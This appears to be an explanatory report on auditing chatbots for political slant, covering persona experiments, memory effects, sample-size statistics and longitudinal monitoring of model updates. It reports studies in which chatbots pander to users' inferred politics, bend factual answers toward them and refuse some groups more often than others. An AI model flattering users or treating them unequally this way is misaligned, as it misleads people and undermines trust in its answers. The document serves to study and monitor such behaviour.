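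Few people on either side of this dispute would want a chatbot to give false claims equal time or to present a value judgement as a fact. They mostly disagree about what counts as a fact and who should decide. A company that declares a question settled can close a debate for hundreds of millions of users, and Hall points out that some things now regarded as facts may turn out to be wrong. But governments can also decide badly. Brookings notes that a White House order requiring "ideological neutrality" from the government's AI suppliers counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological.

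Wikipedia's policy is to cover views in proportion to their support in reliable sources. This avoids giving a fringe theory half of an article, but people then argue about which sources are reliable.

Many political questions also mix facts with values. A question about rent caps, for example, may involve both whether a cap reduces the number of flats to rent, which is a matter of evidence, and whether security for tenants is worth a smaller supply, which is a value judgement. An auditor can score the two parts separately, checking the first against the research and the second for fair treatment of both sides. The auditor needs to choose the factual questions carefully, because if they cover only facts that one party tends to deny, an accurate chatbot will appear to favour the other party.

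## How do you audit a chatbot that adapts to its user?

Even an accurate score describes only the answer the chatbot gave the auditor. A chatbot can adapt to what it knows about its user, so someone else who asks the same question may get a different answer. Partisans who typed the same words into Google got much the same results, but one sentence about the user's politics can reverse the result of a chatbot audit.

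### How a chatbot learns about its user

Some users state their politics outright, but many reveal them gradually through opinions they mention in small talk, and the model receives the whole conversation before each reply. The wording of a question is another clue, since a person who asks about the "death tax" is probably not a Democrat. ChatGPT also has custom instructions, a text box whose contents apply to every conversation, and a memory that keeps notes from earlier ones. Hagar found that such notes can change which publishers a model cites. Even without this context, the format of a question can be a clue, since one that offers four options and asks for exactly one letter probably comes from someone running a test.

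Adapting to these clues helps when a vegetarian asks for a recipe. On political questions it can become sycophancy, which training encourages because human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers.

Even a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one agrees with the user, and raters prefer that one 60% of the time. Suppose too that the model initially writes each answer half the time. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the odds of the agreeable answer grow by a factor of

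(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/*β*)

where *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. With *β* = 0.1, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 58:1, so the model agrees with the user 98% of the time. Real training also rewards accuracy and follows a company's written rules, which can hold agreement in check. Timoneda connects the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

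### Changing only who asks

Most audits put political questions to a model without saying who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Törnberg and Schimmel, tests whether this makes an audit neutral. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a Pew Research Center quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans.

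For the survey questions, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance to compare the model's answers with those of each party's supporters. This is the average number of steps answers must move along the scale to turn one set into the other, divided by the largest possible number. Suppose the options are "agree", "unsure" and "disagree", and the model's answer is "agree". If 70% of Democrats agree, 20% are unsure and 10% disagree, the distance is (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 2 = 0.2. If the Republican figures are 20%, 20% and 60%, the distance is 0.7, so the model's answer is closer to the Democrats' answers.

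Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated both quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, changing only the opening sentence. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another said "progressive Democrat" instead. The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 30 of the most partisan questions, in which the models had to identify which option the asker wanted to hear.

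| Who asks | Survey questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often models said the asker wanted the Democratic option |
|---|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

With the conservative sentence, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. All six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive sentence moved the models left by an average of 0.010 in Wasserstein distance, about an eighth of the 0.081 shift to the right that the conservative sentence produced.

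When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe an asker who had given no identity, 94% of the responses described a researcher, pollster or academic. They conclude that a standard audit partly measures how a model adapts its answers to suit the person it infers is asking, and that this inferred person seems to be on the left.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that identity matters. A model that treats the Democratic option as correct may just predict that the asker wants the correct answer. The researchers also tested the 30 partisan questions with askers who were neither academics nor partisans. Describing the asker as an "ordinary American" answering a survey moved the answers 0.035 to the right, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican, and describing the asker as a student doing homework hardly moved them. Most of the default lean therefore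 seems to remain for these askers, but it is a poor guide to the answers a conservative who mentions their politics will get.

### Did the models have more room to move right?

A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can move at most 25 points further toward them, but it can move 75 points away. The published ranges suggest that the progressive sentence produced roughly half of the largest shift possible in its direction, and the conservative one between about 40% and 80%, depending on the model. Much of the asymmetry disappears when the shifts are measured this way. The eight-to-one ratio probably exaggerates it, because a model that already picks the most Democratic option can't move further left, however sycophantic it is.

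Törnberg and Schimmel say their results fit this ceiling explanation better than the idea that training makes models resist conservatives. The models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. But models that start further left have further to move, so this pattern could arise whatever causes the shift. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

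The opening sentence may be ambiguous too. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the asker, but a model could read it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. It would then be following an instruction rather than flattering the user. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) supports this objection, since it found no notable difference between prompts that began "I am" followed by a politician's name and prompts that began "You are". Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some role-play almost certainly contributes to their result.

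Fu and colleagues provide some contrary evidence in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on news items containing evidence for both sides, and described the user's political group in a separate note. All 13 shifted towards the views typical of that group. The team then gave five of the models a political role of their own. This changed a model's starting position, but hardly changed how far information about the user moved it. If models confused the user with a role, one would expect an explicit role to override the note about the user. The note may still have encouraged tailoring, since the prompt asked for an analysis for a user with that background.

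The same study shows that a chatbot can respond differently to a user's political label than to a user's stated opinion. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave answers 15.8 points apart to users labeled right-wing and left-wing. When users stated an opinion without a label, its answers moved away from that opinion. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of only 4.6 points for labels but 10.3 for opinions. Across all 13 models, susceptibility to labels and susceptibility to opinions had a correlation of −0.76. An audit that used only labels could therefore rank models in almost the opposite order from one that used only opinions.

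### Politics revealed in small talk

Few people begin a conversation by naming their party. In Timoneda's 7,500 conversations with six systems, the personas give opinions instead. In the abortion conversations, the persona says hello, mentions having to decide how to vote, gives its view in three messages, sums up and thanks the chatbot. After these seven messages, it asks "So should abortion be legal?" and presses twice for a direct answer.

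The persona then asks the chatbot to place the persona's politics on a scale from conservative to liberal, which checks whether they came across. The five types of user range from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and a control asks the question without small talk. Timoneda used similar scripts for Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza, and ran each combination of system, topic and user 50 times.

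Two model judges scored the answers about abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that took no position counted as a refusal, even if it explained both sides at length. Many other audits would count such an answer as balanced, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily a fault.

| System | Refusals on abortion | Shift towards the user's side per step | Answers behind this estimate |
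|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 | 649 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 | 65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 | 122 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 | 135 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100% | – | 0 |

Strong conservatives and strong liberals are four steps apart, so a shift of 0.79 points per step adds up to about three points. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 4.82 for strong conservatives and 8.40 for strong liberals.

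A position score can hide whether a chatbot refuses some users more often than others. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma never took one. Scoring every refusal as 5 would place both systems near the middle, although only Gemma treated all users alike.

The shifts are less certain for the systems that usually refused. Timoneda replaced the refusals with whichever extreme scores would weaken the pattern most, and on abortion only GPT-5.5's shift remained. This is a very demanding test, but the other estimates depend on a minority of answers.

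All six systems adapted to the user's taste in pizza, so those that gave the same political answers to everyone were capable of adapting. On climate change, four systems gave strong sceptics and firm believers almost the same answer. Gemma refused to answer sceptics nearly half the time. On a scale where the maximum score of 10 represents the scientific consensus, Grok's answers averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 for strong sceptics. Every system condemned Nazism, even to a user who had expressed some sympathy for it.

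Some chatbots' replies favored one side before the persona asked its direct question. DeepSeek refused to answer about three quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but its replies to the persona's closing summary averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. An auditor who scored only the final answers would miss this difference.

Scores for such replies can also mislead. Claude's replies to the strong conservative's summary all argued for exceptions, such as rape, to the total ban that the persona wanted. They still averaged 2.97, which looks like agreement, because the scale measures the position a reply takes and a ban with exceptions is a restrictive position.

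Grok may also have carried its impression of the user over to another subject. At the end of the abortion conversations, the persona asked whether people should have free access to guns. When Grok took a position, it answered strong opponents of abortion with just "Yes" 35% of the time and never answered supporters of legal abortion that way. The 35% comes from only 46 answers, and Grok's overall shift on guns was not statistically significant when Timoneda used only Claude's scores.

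### The two versions of Grok

Timoneda ran the same abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. The table shows how often each version took a position, with the average score of those answers in parentheses.

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% (9.24) | 29% (4.41) |
| Moderately liberal | 29% (5.05) | 15% (5.05) |
| Undecided | 0% | 7% (3.30) |
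| Moderately conservative | 13% (1.90) | 33% (3.58) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% (0.00) | 16% (0.83) |

The answers that strong liberals received fell by almost five points, from clear support for legal abortion to slightly below the midpoint. Conservatives still received restrictive answers, and more often than before. Someone tracking only the overall average might have missed these changes, because it moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 if refusals count as 5 and each type of user has equal weight.

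The average stayed flat only because most answers were refusals, which Timoneda scored as 5 for this comparison. Without refusals, the averages calculated from the table are about 5.7 for Grok 3 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3. An auditor who reported refusals separately could therefore have noticed a change without dividing users into groups, but would still have needed the groups to find out whose answers had changed.

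The comparison has weaknesses. Timoneda did not preregister the February test, one model judged all the answers, and Grok 3 took a position in only two of its 150 answers to strong conservatives. Nobody can collect more answers now because xAI no longer offers that version.

### Personas that argue back

Timoneda's personas follow a script, so they can't react to what the chatbot writes. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had another model improvise the user's messages. DeepSeek-V3.2 played five characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. Each character had a cranky, a curious and a sympathetic version. DeepSeek tried to win the chatbot over, and ended the conversation when it judged that it had succeeded or never would.

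According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different characters.

The character's politics affected ChatGPT's factual answers more on some subjects than others. After the conversations, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave the far-right character a plain "no" roughly 60% to 70% of the time, and centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time. The other answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Answers about vaccine safety and the main cause of global warming hardly varied with the character's politics.

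A model playing a persona can be sycophantic too. If it gradually adopts the chatbot's view, the two will agree at the end even though the chatbot never changed its position. A GPT-4o check of the transcripts found that in most conditions the persona held its position in over 85% of conversations. The cranky personas almost never changed theirs, and the chatbots pandered to them the most, so drifting personas are unlikely to explain the result.

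Bisbee and colleagues think their experiment probably overestimates pandering in ordinary use, because their characters express their politics more clearly than most people do. So they also studied WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 real English-language conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They counted partisan terms such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", then scored the user's words and ChatGPT's on a scale from −1 to 1. A one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. The figure stayed the same when they compared only conversations on the same topic.

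This is good evidence that ChatGPT's wording followed the user's, but weak evidence that its opinions did. Someone who answers a question about the "death tax" may repeat the term just to be clear. For this reason, Hu and colleagues removed the query's words from Google's snippets before scoring them. The WildChat measurements include such repeated words.

According to Hvylya, a *Financial Times* analysis found that the major chatbots nudge people towards more moderate views, with Grok pulling towards the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This seems to contradict the pandering studies, but both findings can be true, as with the two audits of YouTube, because an answer can lean towards the user's side and still be more moderate than the user.

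### When the sock puppet has to speak

In a search audit, a Democratic and a Republican sock puppet can type exactly the same query, so any difference in their results, beyond chance, comes from the information the search engine has about the accounts. In a chatbot audit, a sock puppet usually has to reveal its politics through what it writes to the chatbot. If the answers differ, the cause could be the sock puppet's politics, but it could also be its tone, its vocabulary or the arguments it happens to use.

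Timoneda's scripts contain several such differences. The strong conservative calls abortion murder, while the strong liberal mentions the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision. Only the undecided persona asks the chatbot "What do you think?" during the small talk. People with these views may well talk like this, but the experiment compares specific remarks as well as political identities.

Auditors can reduce the problem by writing several scripts for each side and combining every political position with every tone, as Bisbee and colleagues did. A control persona could chat for just as long about gardening, which would separate the effect of politics from that of a long conversation. Auditors should also check that each persona conveys the intended politics. When GPT-4o classified the characters' opening statements, it sometimes mistook the far-right character for a far-left one. An auditor should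 ask the chatbot to place the user politically only after the main questions, because asking draws attention to the user's politics. Timoneda asked about guns after asking Grok to place the user, which may have made it easier for Grok to connect guns with the user's politics.

An audit can use real people instead of invented dialogue, as *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (2025) did with 38 participants, but the researcher then has less control over what each person tells the chatbot.

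Auditors can return to the older design when a chatbot stores information about its users, because two accounts with different memories can ask the same question in a new conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried this with GPT-4o. They gave a Republican and a Democratic persona opposing views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, using custom instructions in one version and memory in the other. The two personas and an account with no stored views then each asked eight questions.

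The memories were hard to create. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated the statements up to ten times, so they had to discuss each subject with it. The Democratic persona's view on abortion took eight messages to store, after which its views on diversity programmes and gun control took one each. For the Republican persona, ChatGPT replied with counterarguments and stored nothing after 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten expressing concern about vaccination, so the researchers told it directly to remember these views. The two accounts therefore differed both in their politics and in how much they had argued with ChatGPT.

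Custom instructions visibly affected ChatGPT's answers. When asked for three ways to improve America, it suggested border security, local school choice and term limits for Congress to the Republican persona, and school funding, electoral reform and clean energy to the Democratic one. With memory, its advice to the Republican was milder and concerned national unity, local business and transparency. Its answers to requests for recent news showed no clear political pattern.

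These examples suggest that stored opinions can influence answers on other subjects, but they don't show how often. The researchers collected only one answer to most questions, so they could not separate the effect of the persona from chance. They also measured what share of the distinct words in two answers appeared in both. This share averaged 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic personas with memory, and 0.23 between the Republican persona with memory and the same persona with custom instructions. By this measure, changing how ChatGPT learned the user's views altered its answers about as much as reversing those views. Auditors could run pairs of identical accounts to measure how much answers vary by chance, as Hannák and colleagues did for Google.

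### Slant as a profile

A single slant score can't describe a chatbot that treats users differently. Auditors could instead report the slant for each type of user, together with that group's share of use. If *s* is the slant for a group and *w* is its share, the average slant is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

The table gives an invented example on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

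| Type of user | Share of use | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals conservative views | 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reveals liberal views | 20% | 0 | −0.4 |
| Reveals no political views | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0 | 0 |

Chatbot B's average is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.4) + 0.6 × 0 = 0, the same as Chatbot A's. But 40% of its use produces slanted answers, and people on both sides get answers that favour what they already think. A third chatbot could argue against both sides, giving conservatives −0.4 and liberals 0.4. Its average would also be zero, and its slant would be the same size as Chatbot B's, so an auditor needs to report the direction of the slant for each group.

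The average can also change just because the mix of users changes. If the conservative share of Chatbot B's use falls to 10% and the liberal share rises to 30%, its average becomes −0.08. Publishing the slants and the shares separately would show that only the users had changed. Each row should also give the refusal rate, since scoring refusals as neutral made the change in Grok hard to see.

Even an ideal chatbot may answer different users differently. A libertarian and a socialist who ask how a tax proposal would affect the things they care about should probably get different answers, but they should get the same facts, and a fair account of the other side if they ask for one. The researcher Cen suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and adapt later answers to the conversation (Fortune, 2025). Users could then ask for a tailored answer, but wouldn't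 get one merely because the chatbot had guessed their politics.

Finding the right shares is harder than doing the arithmetic, because outsiders rarely see how people use a chatbot. In several hundred thousand WildChat conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found only three users who called themselves conservative and 39 who called themselves liberal. WildChat's users were not typical of the public, and many more people reveal their views indirectly. Even so, the reversal that Törnberg and Schimmel produced with a party label may affect few ordinary conversations, and the answers to people who reveal nothing may deserve the most weight. Chatbot memory could change this, because someone who mentions their political views once may get answers fitted to those views in every later conversation.

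## How small a slant can an audit detect after a model update?

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot in a day, for every type of user at once. An auditor who scored the old version can score the new one the same way and compare the results. The two scores will almost always differ a little, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. The auditor therefore needs to know the test's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of that size will usually detect.

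### How many answers does a comparison need?

Suppose a judge sorts each answer by whether it favours the left or the right, and the old version's answers divide about evenly. If *p* is the share that favours the left and *d* is the change in that share that the auditor wants to detect, each version must supply roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

answers. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the test will still report a change one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a true change of size *d* four times in five. The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects chance variation, which is greatest when *p* is 50%.

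| Change from a 50% baseline | Independent answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |

Halving the change quadruples the number of answers, because the formula divides by the square of *d*.

Auditors can also use the formula in reverse to find what an existing test could detect. The *Washington Post* seems to have scored about 30 answers per model. Repeating that test on a new version would reliably detect only a change of about 36 points from a 50% baseline. Anthropic's test, with 1,350 pairs of prompts, could detect a change of about 5 points from 50%, or about 2 points from 95%, where chance variation is smaller. A one-point difference between two versions of Claude on that test could easily be due to chance.

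Mistakes by the judge make small changes harder to find. If the judge puts a random 15% of answers on the wrong side, a true change of 5 points shrinks to 3.5 points in the scores. The auditor then needs about 3,200 answers per version instead of 1,570.

### Why 2,000 answers can count as 190

The formula assumes independent answers. Twenty answers to one question about rent caps are not independent, because they mostly repeat what the model tends to write about rent caps. If the auditor collects *m* answers to each prompt, the required sample grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

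design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. It is 0 if those answers are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they all lean the same way.

If an auditor collects 20 answers to each of 100 prompts and *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 2,000 answers carry as much information as 190 independent ones. If the auditor used a different set of 100 prompts for each version, the minimum detectable effect would be about 14 points, compared with 4.4 points if the 2,000 answers were independent. Repeating each prompt 1,000 times would raise the effective sample only to 200, so it is better to write more prompts.

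*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, put up to 24,717 prompts to each of six models and collected one answer per prompt. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to 0. At that setting a model should always pick the most probable next token, so asking again would add little. But one answer at temperature 0 does not show how often users would get a different one.

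Asking both versions the same prompts recovers most of the precision lost to repetition. If a question about rent caps draws left-leaning answers from both versions, that shared lean disappears when the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's. With *K* prompts and *m* answers per prompt from each version, the variance of the average change is

variance = *τ*²/*K* + 2*σ*²/(*K* × *m*)

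where *σ*² is the variance among answers to the same prompt and *τ* is how much the true change differs from prompt to prompt. In the example, *σ*² is 0.125. If the update moved every prompt by the same amount, *τ* would be 0 and the minimum detectable effect would fall from 14 points to about 3. If *τ* were 10 points, it would be about 4.

Repeating each prompt more times shrinks only the second term. The first term reflects chance in the choice of prompts, and it matters whenever the auditor wants to generalize beyond those 100 to other political questions. Using the same prompts twice also can't make up for a poor selection. If none of them concerns immigration, even a very precise audit will miss a change on immigration.

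### When the slant is concentrated

An update may change a few political answers a lot and leave most unchanged. Suppose the share of left-leaning answers rises by 20 points on 5% of the prompts and stays the same on the rest. The average rises by 1 point, and an auditor who looks only at the average needs about 39,200 answers per version to detect the change.

An auditor who tests only the affected 5% of prompts needs about 98 answers per version. A random sample of all prompts needs about 1,960 answers per version to include 98 from the affected group. Analyzing that group separately within the random sample still takes about 95% fewer answers than pooling all the results, and the auditor doesn't need to know in advance which prompts to ask more often.

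An auditor can divide the responses by topic, type of user, language or kind of request. Shifts in different subsets may also cancel out in the average, as they nearly did when Timoneda compared two versions of Grok. But the calculation assumes that the auditor chose the subset before looking at the results. An auditor who searches many subsets for the largest shift will usually find one that looks striking, whether or not the model has changed.

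### The cost of looking everywhere

If an auditor tests 100 slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about five will show a significant change anyway. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is above 99%.

In Hagar's experiment on memory, for example, the note about the user's houseplant had no detectable effect on average, but it moved Claude Opus 5.5's citations 0.133 to the right on the measure of partisan balance. That was slightly more than the average effect of a note that the user was a Republican. By the usual test, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. However, Hagar made 30 comparisons, measuring five outcomes for each of six models, so chance alone would produce one or two results like this.

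The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05%, and the auditor needs about 233 answers per version in a slice, instead of 98, to detect a 20-point change. For the seven main comparisons, Hagar used Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict. The smallest p-value had to be below 5% divided by seven, the next smallest below 5% divided by six, and so on.

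As long as both versions of a chatbot are available, auditors can also use the first round to identify slices that may have shifted, then collect fresh answers for those slices. Most social scientists can't gather new data so easily. If five of the identified slices are false alarms and each is retested at the 5% level, on average only 0.25 of them will be flagged again.

The problem grows when an auditor also repeats the checks over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) introduced AI Watchman, a system that uses more than 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics to track which subjects models refuse to discuss. An auditor who tested every topic at the 5% level each week would typically get about 21 false alarms each time.

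*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes two apparent changes that AI Watchman detected. GPT-4.1 may have become much more likely to refuse prompts about Israel in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. A month later, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, then returned to normal a week later.

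A yearly audit would miss concentrated changes like these. But with hundreds of topics, some random fluctuations are bound to coincide with news on the same subject, which can make them look deliberate. Metaxa and Engler accept that their data can't prove a cause. A second batch of abortion prompts could at least have shown whether the rise was real, but it had to be run that same week.

### Comparing versions side by side

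Search auditors ran their queries simultaneously, and a chatbot auditor can do much the same by sending each prompt to the old and new versions of a model on the same day, in random order. Both versions may be available for a while, because programmers can often request a specific dated version instead of using the general name that always points to the latest version.

Testing the old and new versions in random order also protects against unexpected problems during the audit. If an auditor tests the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, a fault in the auditor's own software on Tuesday will look like an effect of the update. Hagar similarly ran trials in random order so that an unannounced update halfway through would not affect one condition more than another.

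The auditor can measure noise by asking each version the same questions twice, much as search auditors used identical control accounts. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, used this method to study the effect of ChatGPT's memory in the days before the 2026 midterms. The project had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the two memory-off answers showed how much answers varied by chance.

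Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than that, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, which would be a change of 5 points from a 50% baseline in the table above. These results are preliminary and concern memory rather than an update, but the same design would work for comparing an old version with a new one.

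### When the old version is gone

Metaxa and Engler point out that auditors can't find out later how last year's model would have answered a question nobody asked it then. An auditor therefore has to build an archive of answers before knowing what will change.

The size of that archive limits every later comparison. With 500 independent answers from the old version and 500 from the new one, the minimum detectable effect is about 9 points. Even an unlimited number of answers from the new version would only reduce it to about 6 points, because the uncertainty about the old version remains. It makes sense to collect a large sample of answers from every version while it is available, including answers on topics that seem uninteresting at the time.

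An archive also needs details about each request and response. The Swedish study recorded the model name it requested, the model name returned, the time, the length of each answer and any errors. One of its models was called "gpt-chat-latest", a name that would do little to help anyone repeating the study a year later identify the version tested.

Comparing new answers with archived ones mixes the effect of the update with the effect of time. If the chatbot searches the web, its sources will have changed too. The auditor can reduce this problem with questions whose answers shouldn't depend on recent events, and by tracking a control model that has not changed:

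effect of update = (new version now − old version then) − (control now − control then)

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, is a good control because no company can update the auditor's copy. If the control's scores also change, something other than the update is affecting the scores.

The judge has to stay the same too. Suppose a company updates the model that serves as the judge, and the updated judge classes an extra 3% of all answers as left-leaning. The chatbot would then appear to have moved 3 points to the left since last year, even if it had not changed. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the same open-weight judge, or by using the latest judge to rescore the archived answers from both years. The old and new answers should be mixed together, with no labels showing which version wrote them.

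Even if the judge stays the same, it can make new mistakes when the chatbot's answers change. If the new version writes longer answers or uses more headings, the style may affect the judge's verdicts on slant. People should therefore check a sample of those verdicts for each version.

### Three jumps during the 2024 election

The most detailed record of how models changed during a campaign comes from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They combined 573 questions with 22 ways of asking them to make more than 12,000 prompts, and sent most of these to 12 models every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024.

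The questions fell into groups that helped separate changes in the models from changes in the world. Answers about a candidate's record before 2024, for example, should have stayed the same, while answers about who would win could reasonably change during the campaign. The team also asked 32 control questions from tests of maths, medicine and general knowledge. Eight models had no internet access, so campaign news could not reach them unless a company changed something.

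To compare such varied answers, Cen and colleagues used software that converts each text into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far each answer was from that model's average answer to the same question, using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

where **u** is the list of numbers for one answer and **v** is the average list. Two lists that point in the same direction have a distance of 0.

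The results showed lasting jumps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the last has a clear explanation. That day, the general name "gpt-4o" began to point to a version from August instead of one from May, and among the models without internet access, only GPT-4o's answers jumped. This is evidence that the method can detect a real update.

The jump on 3 September is stranger, because it affected several models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues could not explain it. Rival companies are unlikely to update several models on the same day, and the team had requested a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which should not have changed. The Perplexity model was also replaced by another on that date, so the researchers may have changed something in their own software then. Running an open-weight control model through the same software could have tested this.

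Another jump probably did come from the researchers' settings. To save money, they cut off every answer after 128 tokens. In mid-October, more answers from the version of GPT-4o with internet access began to hit that limit, which may be why its scores jumped.

The models' answers also varied from day to day at temperature 0, even without internet access, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's varied more than Claude 3 Haiku's. Cen and colleagues could not identify the source. An auditor therefore has to measure the noise that remains at temperature 0. Many daily answers were nearly or exactly identical, though, so the researchers warn against reading their error bars as confidence intervals. Because a hundred copies of one answer count as a single observation, asking every day helps date a change but adds much less to an estimate of its size.

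Collecting all this was expensive. The team spent $33,482 and used another $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

### Watching the 2026 midterms

MIT researchers built the LLM Election Observatory, a dashboard that tracked popular chatbots' answers about the 2026 midterms in real time, according to Abazorius (2026) in *Q&A*. One of its creators, Chara Podimata, had worked on the 2024 study. Hagar also used the dashboard's records as the source of the five questions and 40 of the 50 articles in the memory experiment.

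Another project, Voting Monitor, checks eight consumer AI models daily and compares each change with a normal daily range. Its page *Michigan Senate Race 2026* reported on 1 November that nothing had moved beyond that range. On the same day, one Grok model favoured the Republican candidate by 12.5 points, while the chatbots as a group favoured the Democrat. A monitor that flags only changes will not flag a lean like this.

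A daily range is a sensible estimate of noise, but it can miss gradual drift. If a score normally fluctuates by 2 points and drifts by 0.2 points a day, no single day will look unusual, but after 60 days the score will have moved by 12 points. Auditors should therefore also compare each week's scores with a fixed starting point.

None of these projects gives a good estimate of how far a typical update shifts political slant. Cen and colleagues measured change but not its political direction, and Timoneda compared two versions of Grok, which is only one case. When planning an audit, it is safest to assume that a shift could be small on average but large on a few subjects.

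### Has the model changed without notice?

Sometimes an auditor doesn't know whether the model has been updated. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) addresses this with a statistical test that compares a sample from the model the auditor expects with a sample from whatever the API is serving now. The test assesses whether both samples could plausibly have come from the same model.

The logic resembles the randomization test that Hagar used. The auditor calculates how different the two samples are, then shuffles the labels "old" and "new" and calculates the difference again. After thousands of shuffles, the auditor can see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the auditor concludes that the model has probably changed. When each version gives several answers to the same prompt, the auditor has to relabel those answers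 together, or the test will treat them as independent evidence.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It compared the services' answers with those of the official models on tests of maths, science and harmful requests. On the maths and science questions, one service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed detectably from the real ones.

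The researchers caution that passing such a test doesn't prove that a service is genuine, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. Political audits have the same limit. A company could change how its model discusses abortion without changing how it solves algebra problems, so the sample has to include political prompts.

The test can also be too sensitive. The data behind *Model Equality Testing* include models whose weights had been rounded to save computing power and models that added a hidden statistical pattern to their text. With enough answers, a test could detect either change even if it had no political effect. The test works best as a low-effort check for deciding when to run a full audit of slant.

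### Is the change political, and does it matter?

An audit can detect a change in a chatbot's answers without showing what the change means politically. One of the changes that Cen and colleagues found on 24 September was in how Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted voters' opinions of Kamala Harris. It had been describing her rating as "net unfavorable", and the next day it referred to "the challenges she faces in public perception". Answers to other questions changed in similarly mild ways. But cosine distance doesn't show the direction of a change, and one softer phrase about one candidate doesn't show that the model had moved towards the Democrats.

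To show that a change is political, an auditor has to compare its effect on the two sides. Suppose an update raises the refusal rate from 5% to 15% for requests to argue a left-wing position, and from 5% to 8% for requests to argue a right-wing one. The model now refuses both kinds of request more often, but the increase is 7 points larger for left-wing requests. If both rates had risen to 15%, the model would have changed a lot without gaining any new slant.

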